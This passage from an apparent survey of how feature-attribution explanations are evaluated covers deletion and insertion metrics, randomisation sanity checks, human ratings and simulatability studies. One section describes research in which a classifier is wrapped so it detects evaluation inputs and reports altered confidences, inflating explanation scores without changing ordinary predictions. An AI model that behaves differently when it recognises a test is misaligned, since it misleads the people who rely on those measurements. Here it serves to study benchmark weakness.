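A method may score differently from a random ranking only because of the shape of the holes it makes, since scattered and compact holes affect a network differently. Comparing the attribution map with its reverse helps control for this, because the reversed map is equally smooth and has the same boundaries. If reversing the map hardly changes the result, the metric isn't measuring whether the order is right. The reversed map usually starts with the background, though, so it doesn't control for the size and position of the highlighted region. A heat map from a different image would control for those better.

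### Settings chosen after the fact

A researcher who knows that rankings depend on the settings can look for settings that favour a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tried this with LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP. They allowed only common choices: three step sizes, three fillers (blur and two kinds of noise), and attributions with or without normalisation. A reviewer would probably accept any of the 18 resulting combinations. On handwritten digits, replacing uniform noise with blur alone moved LRP from last place to first.

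For each method, they then searched the combinations for one that favoured it. The table shows the deletion areas for PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays. Lower values are better, and the areas are on a larger scale than those in earlier sections.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| no method (standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
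| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method comes first under some settings. The gradient and KernelSHAP win by only small margins, but if a paper reported just one row, its readers would not know that other methods win in other rows.

On ImageNet, the plain gradient came first with the standard settings and with all three of the chosen ones. This doesn't show that larger images are safe from manipulation, because the search compared the favoured method's area with the sum of the other two, which can lead to settings where all the areas are large rather than ones where the favoured method wins. Averaged over all the combinations, the gradient had the worst rank of the three, so it must have lost in some of them.

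As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging each method's rank over every accepted combination of settings. They call this average the Mean Resilience Rank. With three methods, the best gets 0, the next 1/3 and the last 2/3 under each combination. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The ranks varied so much between settings that the difference between LRP and KernelSHAP means little.

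Wickstrøm and colleagues list several drawbacks. The computation grows quickly with the number of settings, the ranks depend on which other methods are compared, and someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. A badly chosen list could make manipulation easier. Averaging also treats all the settings as equally relevant. As the linear model with two correct rankings showed, using different fillers can mean making different comparisons, and if a user needs only one of them, the average is the wrong figure. It would then be better to choose the setting for a stated reason before seeing any results.

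### A model that recognises the test

A test's settings affect only the measurement. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) instead changed the model, and improved its explanations' scores without changing the explanations. The title of their paper, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, refers to the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

They tested comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which require running the model on the highlighted words alone and on the rest of the text. Both altered texts are easy to tell from ordinary writing. Hsia and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a detector, to recognise them, and wrapped it around the original classifier:

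1. If the detector identifies a complete text, the original classifier handles it as usual.
2. If it identifies highlighted words from a text that the classifier called "positive", the wrapper reports a confidence of 1 in "positive".
3. If it identifies the remainder of such a text, the wrapper reports a confidence of 0 in "positive".

The wrapper treats "negative" texts the same way. In one of their examples, the classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Its confidence is 0.8 on the highlighted words alone and 0.4 on the rest, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper changes the 0.8 to 1 and the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible value for this text.

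Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of the sufficiency gap so that high values are good. With $c$ for the confidence on the full text, their two measures add up to

$$\left[F(x_R) - c\right] + \left[c - F(x_{\setminus R})\right] = F(x_R) - F(x_{\setminus R})$$

The sum is the difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, and in the example it rises from 0.4 to that maximum. The confidence on the full text cancels out, so the sum depends only on the model's outputs on two altered texts that no user would submit. A wrapper that controls those outputs can therefore control the sum without changing any ordinary prediction.

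The next table shows the results on film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 both with and without the wrapper.

| Highlighted words chosen by | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Reversed sufficiency before | Reversed sufficiency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
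| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

Sufficiency hardly changed for the first three methods because the classifier was already about 99% confident in its predictions on full reviews, which left almost no room for improvement. For the same reason, the value of 0.12 in the last row should be impossible. That row is identical to the one for random highlights on BoolQ, so it may be a copying error. The conclusion does not depend on it, because on reports of clinical trials the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, far above the 0.16 that LIME got without a wrapper.

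The experiment shows that a high score does not guarantee a good explanation, even when the model's predictions are accurate and unchanged, and that comparing scores across models is unsafe when people who want a good score can alter the model. It doesn't show that scores for ordinary models are meaningless. An ordinary classifier hasn't been trained to recognise the test, so its confidence may fall because the removed words mattered. Hsia and colleagues also had to train a new detector for each pair of model and attribution method, which would be impossible in a benchmark that supplies a fixed model.

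The scores are arguably correct for the wrapped model, since its output does collapse when the highlighted words are missing. But we cannot infer the reasons for the original prediction from that collapse, because the wrapped model uses different computations for complete and incomplete texts.

Training on masked texts may not solve the problem. EVAL-X, a metric by Jethani and colleagues, uses a separate evaluator trained to predict the correct label from randomly masked texts. The score is the evaluator's accuracy when given only the highlighted words. The metric is meant to catch highlights that merely encode the answer, for example through the word positions discussed earlier.

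Hsia and colleagues passed the test by highlighting the words most typical of the predicted label in the training data. Apart from that label, their highlights contained no information about the classifier. With ten words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time on film reviews, close enough to the classifier's own 92.5% to count as a pass. When they could query the evaluator, one word was enough. The test has this weakness even when nobody has tampered with the classifier, because words typical of "positive" reviews are a good explanation only if the classifier relied on them.

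### Training a model to have better explanations

Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, also change the model, but openly and to make its explanations more faithful. They fine-tune an image classifier with two extra terms in its training objective. One raises the probability of the correct class when only the top-ranked pixels are present, and the other lowers it when those pixels are missing. Insertion and deletion scores both improved for 57.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images explained with Grad-CAM, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

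These training terms encourage the same behaviour that Hsia and colleagues programmed by hand, namely high confidence on the explanation and low confidence on the rest. Here, though, a single network has to handle both complete and incomplete images, so it may come to rely on the highlighted pixels. Sensitivity-n also improved, which is some evidence for this, since it removes random sets of regions and was not part of the training objective. But the training also made the network familiar with masked images, which could by itself improve all of these measures. In either case, the better explanations describe the new classifier rather than the original one.

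### Optimising the ranking and leaving the model alone

Other methods keep the model fixed and search for the feature ranking with the best curves. This is difficult with gradient descent because a small change in an attribution usually leaves the order of the features unchanged, so the gradient of the area under the curve is usually zero. Møller and colleagues get around this by adding random noise to the attributions before each selection of the top $k$ pixels, and by treating the cut-off as gradual when they compute gradients. Ra-NEM, their method from the previous section, trains a second network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input and produces the heat map.

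Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 over four image classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM took about 0.004 seconds per explanation, and RISE almost 13. On VGG16, however, RISE scored higher, 0.532 to 0.395. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a ranking without running the classifier on altered copies of the image.

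They also checked whether Ra-NEM had merely adapted to particular fillers. It outscored RISE and integrated gradients with noise, zeros and blur, but it had been trained with all three. The result for a version trained only with noise is more informative. On the standard test, which uses blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, that version scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the full version's 0.468. When they randomised the classifier's weights, the heat maps changed almost completely. This shows that Ra-NEM does not ignore the classifier, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, since scrambling the activations that Ra-NEM uses would change its output anyway.

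In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a similar network, AHA. Training uses a soft version of sorting, in which a region can be, for example, 70% inside the top ten. They warn that optimising individual pixels would let the network exploit the classifier's weaknesses, so AHA learns to rank the cells of a grid instead. The grid's size and position change at every step, and a penalty discourages isolated peaks.

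The table compares AHA with two methods for vision transformers. TIS removes subsets of the image patches and measures how the output changes. MDA searches for the best order and size of attributions for each image. Each value is the difference between two areas, and higher values are better.

| Test | AHA | TIS | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, 5,000 selected images | 0.716 | 0.565 | 0.624 |
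| ROAD, same images | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.498 |
| MAS, which also uses the attribution values, same images | 0.471 | 0.230 | 0.497 |
| Insertion minus deletion, 50,000 images and three fillers | 0.473 | 0.496 | 0.456 |

AHA's lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012 on ROAD, which fills holes from neighbouring pixels. TIS is ahead on the full set of images when scores are averaged over three fillers. AHA still does well on tests it was not trained to optimise, but it loses most of the large advantage it has in the first row.

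Schinagl and colleagues also used an explainer trained for one vision transformer to explain a second one. It scored 0.650, compared with 0.715 for the explainer trained for the second transformer. They regard this as a strength, because similar classifiers probably rely on similar parts of an object. But 0.650 is also higher than the 0.624 that MDA achieved by experimenting on the second transformer itself. An explainer can therefore score well on this test by learning which parts of an image are generally used by classifiers, without learning what distinguishes the one it is supposed to explain.

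Search methods don't need a second network. A greedy search divides the image into regions and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a score combining the effects of keeping the selected regions and of removing them. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by discarding unpromising regions and comparing only the best candidates. The table shows the paper's results for CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained on images and captions, using 50 regions per image.

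| Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | μ-fidelity | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 | 872 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 | 5,000 |
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 | not reported |

Like the faithfulness correlation described earlier, μ-fidelity compares the total attribution of random sets of regions with the drop in the score when those regions are removed. The search methods did not optimise it. The gradient did best on this measure, although its insertion and deletion areas were by far the worst. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the search methods, which rank the regions but do not give each one a calibrated value. Even so, their large gains in insertion and deletion did not bring a corresponding gain in μ-fidelity.

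In all three studies, the method's developers chose and ran the checks. The results support the claim that the rankings capture something real about the classifiers, but they do not show that the explanations are better by as much as the optimised areas suggest.

### Whether to optimise the metric

Hsia and colleagues do not consider it cheating to optimise for a benchmark, because benchmarks exist to be optimised. Reducing the error on ImageNet, for example, required real advances in computer vision. If people can score well on an explanation benchmark without producing better explanations, Hsia and colleagues blame the benchmark. Møller and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts deletion and insertion curves as a definition of faithfulness should optimise them directly instead of hoping that another procedure will score well.

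This argument is convincing for narrow claims about a fixed model. If a search finds five regions that keep 80% of the score when a particular filler replaces the rest of the input, those regions are sufficient in that sense, however the search found them. A method that doesn't find them has missed a short sufficient explanation.

A good score does not by itself show how the model reached its decision. A search that tries hundreds of combinations can find one that happens to get a strong response, as the random word searches on ordinary text classifiers did. Gu and colleagues also searched images that CLIP had misclassified for evidence of the correct class, and greedy search still reached an insertion area of 0.483. That score could mean either that CLIP detected the evidence but gave more weight to something else, or that the search found fragments that favour the correct class only when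 the rest of the image is missing.

Using the same metric to produce and compare explanations also favors methods designed for it. A fairer comparison would use different images, fillers and measures from those used in training, and include cases where the researchers know what the model has learned.

Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it recognised all the sunglasses images with circles. An AHA explainer trained on the original classifier highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. When they optimised the deletion and insertion areas for a few steps on each test image, using the new classifier, the highlight moved to the circle. In this example, optimising the metric corrected a plausible but outdated explanation, though the evidence is limited to a few pictures and a single,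 very simple shortcut.

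## What human ratings of explanations measure

The tests described so far all run the model on altered inputs. Researchers also judge explanations by how they look to people, without asking those people to use them in a task. These judgements measure plausibility, but many papers have presented them as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Ratings, overlap and inspection

The most direct method is to ask people for their opinion. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) showed people a question, a system's answer and the sentences the system had selected as its reasons. Participants then rated statements such as "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct." Other studies ask people which of two explanations they prefer.

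A second method collects human judgements in advance. People mark the words or image regions that justify the correct label, and the researcher measures how well an explanation matches the marks. If $R$ is the rationale and $H$ is the set of words that people marked, two common measures are

$$\text{intersection over union} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R \cup H|} \qquad \text{token F1} = \frac{2\,|R \cap H|}{|R| + |H|}$$

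Suppose a reader marks "acting is superb" in the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb", and the rationale consists of "but" and "superb". The two sets share one of their four distinct words, so the intersection over union is 0.25 and the token F1 is 0.4. For a single text, the two measures always rank rationales in the same order.

For images, the pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest attribution. It counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the box that people drew around the object, and the score is the share of images with a hit. The attributions of all the other pixels could be noise without affecting the score.

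The third method is inspection, in which the researcher looks at some heat maps and decides whether they make sense. Nauta and colleagues found that many papers offer no other evidence.

### Two models, one rating

A rater sees the input, the output and the explanation, but not the computation that connects them. In a thought experiment by Schuff and colleagues, an explanation describes how system A works and convinces its users. System B, which gives the same answer for different reasons, then replaces A, but the explanation stays the same. It is as convincing as before because nothing the users see has changed, but it is no longer faithful.

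Two classifiers could both give a photograph of a husky in snow a score of 0.9 for "husky", even if one relies on the dog and the other on the snow. The table shows invented results for two heat maps.

| Region highlighted | Average rating out of 5 | Overlap with the dog's outline | Dog-based classifier's score with the region covered | Snow-based classifier's score with the region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
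| dog | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| snow | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each map's rating and overlap score are the same whichever classifier it is meant to explain. Only the last two columns depend on the classifier. For the snow-based classifier, the ratings are misleading because people prefer the false map to the true one.

Human ratings can rank a less faithful method above a more faithful one, even if most good classifiers rely on the right evidence and plausible explanations are therefore usually faithful. Suppose a classifier relies on the dog in 90 of 100 photographs and on the snow in the other 10. A method that always highlights the dog, without ever running the classifier, would have an average rating of 4.5. A perfectly faithful method would average only 4.2, because people would give lower ratings to the ten maps that highlight snow.

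Raters could also discover the reliance on snow from the classifier's results on other photographs, for instance if it failed to recognise huskies on grass. But they would then be testing the model rather than judging how the map looks.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* gives a real example of networks that agree for different reasons. The researchers took an untrained VGG-16 with random weights and adjusted ImageNet photographs so that it would classify them correctly. It was right on 99.96% of the adjusted photographs, while a trained VGG-16 was right on 72.23% of the originals. The changes were too small for people to notice, so when both networks classified a photograph correctly, a viewer would see the same picture and label. Grad-CAM's maps highlighted the objects for the trained network but looked much less sensible for the untrained one. A plausibility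 measure would penalize Grad-CAM for the second set of maps, although an untrained network has no reason to rely on objects.

The same researchers also altered a linear classifier of handwritten digits so that the top left corner pixel made the largest contribution to every class's score. They explained each score by multiplying the weights by the pixel values, which is exact for a linear model. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing game score fell from 100% to 0%. The alteration raised all the class scores equally, so the corner pixel had no influence on which digit the classifier chose, and an explanation of that choice could reasonably leave it out. But these explanations were of the class scores, and they were correct despite scoring 0%.

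### Randomising the model

A heat map meant to explain a model should change when the model is replaced. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

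Randomizing the model's weights substantially changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Maps from guided backpropagation, the gradient method that discards negative signals, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the one from guided backpropagation. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses neither a model nor training data. Such a map can look convincing because viewers expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline.

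Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. In an area of uniform colour the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. At an edge different units are active, so the gradient changes. Edges can therefore show up in the map even if the network has learned nothing.

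The results for integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of the bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values accounts for much of this. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and 2, the products are 0, 0, 3 and 2. If a random network's gradients are −1, 3, −2 and 4, the products are 0, 0, −2 and 4. If the signs are ignored, both maps are blank on the left and bright on the right, like the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for real explanations even when the network was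 trained on shuffled labels. This is strong evidence against relying on inspection, and it does not require anyone to know what the correct map looks like.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a map can stay the same for a trained network and a random one because of the choice of task, rather than a fault in the method. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to it too, so even a good method could give similar maps for both.

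They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also distinguished the two networks in their tasks with digits. Their evidence consists largely of example maps, but they knew which object the trained network had to use. The results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the network's weights, though it may still not reveal differences between networks on ordinary photographs.

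Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One common measure of how similar two maps are is the structural similarity index, which compares them patch by patch. It contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that outputs noise would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

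Binder and colleagues also argue that faithful maps should keep some of their original pattern when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so its attribution should stay near zero. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its outputs remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. Guided backpropagation also failed when all the weights were random, a case this argument doesn't cover.

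Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients in an occlusion test that replaced patches with blurred ones, although they had done worse in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the randomisation test. But guided backpropagation did badly in Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiments, so tests based on removal also disagree with each other about it.

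The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces its own attribution maps. After complete randomisation, these maps were still nearly identical to the originals by cosine similarity (0.963), but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps whose values are all positive. For example, the maps (10, 11, 9, 10) and (10, 9, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the patches in opposite orders.

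Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several, and Sarpong and Commey call passing it necessary but not sufficient. Passing shows little, since noise also passes. "Necessary" is too strong if the test randomises only the top layers or uses a task with a single object. But a method that fails under complete randomisation, on several tasks and with a suitable similarity measure, is a poor choice for finding out what a network has learned.

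### How human judgements relate to removal tests

Whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful is an empirical question. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, compared a word-deletion test with human judgements of highlighted texts. The texts were film reviews and newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. In the main human test, participants guessed the classifier's output rather than rating the explanation. Nguyen collected 8,100 judgements from 445 people on the reviews and 7,200 from 406 people on the posts, with five people judging each explanation.

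The table shows the rank correlation between the share of people who guessed correctly and the average drop in the classifier's score as the top ten words were deleted. If people did better with more faithful highlights, the correlations would be positive.

| Classifier's prediction | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 0.156 | −0.161 |
| True negative | 0.153 | −0.027 |
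| False positive | 0.290 | 0.172 |
| False negative | 0.367 | 0.343 |

Most of these correlations are weak, though Nguyen calls them moderate. They are higher for texts the classifier got wrong, where people could not get the answer just by reading the text. Only five people judged each explanation, so chance differences in who they were also push the correlations towards zero.

The value for newsgroup posts is negative because the classifier relied on features that people found meaningless. In one post from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "fill" and "proofs". All the highlighted words were more common in the Christianity group, and deleting a few of them changed the prediction. The highlights were therefore accurate, but people guessed "atheism".

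The agreement was closer when Nguyen compared averages. On film reviews, participants' confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.40 for random highlights, 3.56 for LIME with 500 samples and 3.67 to 3.70 for the three best methods, and the deletion scores followed nearly the same order. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten highlighted words with random ones in another experiment, the average deletion score fell from 0.263 to 0.041, and accuracy on the true positives fell from 94% to 74%. Noticing that most of the highlights are random is much easier than telling two good methods apart, and people can evidently do it, at least for film reviews, where the classifier often relies on words such as "hilarious" that any reader would pick.

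*ICE* (2026) found no relation between overlap and faithfulness for individual explanations. It used e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI dataset in which people have marked the important words, and three language models with between 1.5 and about 7 billion parameters. For each model, it correlated the intersection over union with a faithfulness score based on altering the text, once for attention and once for gradients. The six correlations ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, with 351 to 493 examples each. With samples of this size, a true correlation between the scores above about 0.14 is unlikely, but the two properties could still be related if one of the scores is too noisy to reveal it.

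Maps of where people direct their attention can still score well, on average, in deletion and insertion tests. *GLIMPSE* (2025) tested such maps on models that respond to images in text. Over the first 30% of image patches, the human maps had a deletion area of 0.589, compared with 0.723 for the model's raw attention and 0.782 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Their insertion area, where higher is better, was 0.502, about twice that of either method. The human maps contain no information about the model, so they probably did well because people and the model tend to rely on the same parts of a picture. They would do equally well for any other model that relied on those parts, and they could not reveal a case where this model relied on something else.

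Explanations that are more plausible to people on average are not always more faithful to the model. In *ERASER*, attention weights generally matched human marks better than gradients did but had lower comprehensiveness. Nielsen and colleagues note that networks trained to withstand noise tend to have more plausible heat maps, but these maps were not generally more faithful on their test. This result is weaker evidence because the test favours the plain gradient and the networks differed in accuracy.

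### What ratings do measure

Schuff and colleagues set faithfulness aside and tested whether the usual overlap scores reflect what people think of an explanation. They recruited 75 crowdworkers to judge 15 question-answering systems, ten of them real entries in a public competition and five artificial. Five people judged each system, and each person saw 25 questions. Most of the correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5, so overlap with human marks is a doubtful substitute even for asking people directly.

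Participants rated several statements, including that the explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They had no way to check whether the explanation was faithful to the model, which is what this statement appears to be about. Schuff and colleagues looked for groups of scores that varied together, and found that ratings of this statement grouped with those for helpfulness and ease of use. This suggests that people were reporting a general impression, although 15 systems are too few to establish the grouping firmly.

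Factors that have little to do with the model also affect that impression. Schuff and colleagues cite experiments in which a word's length affected how important people thought it was in a heat map, and in which people's existing beliefs affected which explanation method they preferred. They also cite a study in which users rated one decision aid as more helpful and trustworthy but performed better with another.

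Ratings are still the right way to measure whether an explanation is clear, how much effort it takes to read, and whether people would use it, because only people can report these things. The answers depend on who is asked, since a heat map over a text may suit a developer looking for faults but not a customer who has never seen one. A faithful explanation does its readers no good if they cannot understand it or refuse to use it, so it makes sense to collect ratings from the intended readers after other tests have established that the explanation is accurate.

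Human marks can also help test faithfulness if the researchers know from other evidence what the model uses. For example, Yona and Greenfeld added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, which they could not have done without using the relevant object. A map that highlighted the wrong object would therefore have been wrong about the network as well as implausible. In their task with pairs of ImageNet pictures, accuracy was only about 77%, so the network may sometimes have relied on the wrong picture, and a map that highlighted that picture would have been harder to interpret.

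Implausible explanations can be useful because they show where to look for a fault. In one of Nguyen's film review examples, the explanation highlighted the names "quentin" and "clint", along with "hair" and "unhappy". The classifier had wrongly labelled the review positive because it had learned from its training data to associate such names with praise. Nguyen would have missed this weakness by rejecting the explanation for looking odd. *A Unified Study* attributes any conflict with human expectations to the model rather than the explanation, which is right only if the explanation is faithful. An investigator can check this by changing the suspicious feature, for example by replacing "quentin" with another name, and seeing whether the classifier's score changes.

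## Whether explanations help people predict and check a model

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. A model is simulatable if people can do this, and an explanation is useful in this sense if it makes their predictions more accurate. Researchers can check the predictions against what the model does, so participants can't do well just by liking the explanation.

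Simulatability has two forms. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output for it and an altered version of the input, and predicts the output for the altered version. For the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb", a person doing forward simulation predicts whether the classifier will label it "positive". In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts the label after "superb" is changed to "adequate".

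### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Predicting a model's output (forward simulation) is trivial if the explanation contains the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that LIME's explanations include a predicted probability, so participants would only have to read it. An explanation can also reveal the answer less obviously, for example when the positions of the highlighted words encode the label.

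Hase and Bansal use four controls:

- Participants study explanations for some inputs and predict the outputs for others. In the counterfactual test, the explanation covers only the original input.
- Participants also make predictions without explanations, after seeing the same examples, which gives a baseline.
- The classifier is right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half. If it were right on 90%, participants could predict 90% of its outputs by giving the correct label and ignoring the explanations.
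- Participants have to answer every question. Otherwise a method could look good because people answered only the few questions to which its explanations clearly applied.

### Predicting classifiers of text and tables

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three and tested ten a second time with a different method and dataset, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews, and another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

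In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for up to 32 new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered inputs before and after seeing explanations for the original inputs.

The experiment included three other explanations besides LIME and Anchors. A prototype network classifies an input by its similarity to stored training examples and shows the closest one. A decision-boundary explanation lists small edits that lead to the opposite prediction. A composite explanation combines the other four methods. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

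| Method | Reviews | Income table | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

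The first two columns group the answers by dataset, and the last two group the same answers by type of test. Without explanations, participants were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on the income table.

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on the income table and the prototype network in the counterfactual test. If no method had any effect, one such result would be expected by chance, so these two need replication. The other 18 do not show that the methods are useless. LIME's interval for reviews, for example, runs from a loss of nearly 9 points to a gain of more than 10, and a gain that large would matter in practice.

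Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system produced its output. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points, so the ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped. The composite explanation received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy.

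### Learning a classifier's habits from heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise designs in which the same people always make predictions first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone could improve the later predictions. They assigned each participant to only one condition. Participants studied images with the classifier's predictions and heat maps, then predicted the classifier's output for new images without heat maps. A map that merely encodes the answer doesn't help in this test, because people have to learn a rule from the examples.

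The researchers recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, with 30 people per condition after exclusions. In the first task, a classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In the second, a classifier distinguished types of leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified.

Colin and colleagues measured a method's utility by dividing the accuracy of participants who had studied its heat maps by the accuracy of those who had studied the same images without heat maps, so 1 means no benefit. They averaged utility over three sessions of study and testing. A control group studied maps that highlighted visually striking regions and did not depend on the classifier.

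| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy on huskies and wolves from an average of 62% to 82%. The control map did not help, so having something highlighted does not by itself explain the gain. On ImageNet, however, no heat map improved people's predictions, and Grad-CAM had the lowest utility. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method tested, but Grad-CAM's simple average utility over the three tasks is slightly higher, 1.11 against 1.09. The ranking changes from task to task, so the average matters little to a user who has only one of these tasks.

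The difference between the tasks makes sense, because someone who sees the background highlighted in several wolf photographs can form a rule that applies to the next one. The mistakes on ImageNet may have no single cause, in which case there is no such rule to learn.

### Deciding whether a prediction is right

Predicting a model's output is still an artificial exercise, since people usually consult a model to make a decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn against relying on such exercises, or on stated trust, to evaluate explanations. In their study, mentioned in the previous section, people performed better with the decision aid they trusted less. Schuff and colleagues also report that people's ratings did not predict their own performance. Prediction exercises may mislead because participants have to study the explanation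 to answer, whereas in a real decision they can ignore it and accept or reject the model's advice.

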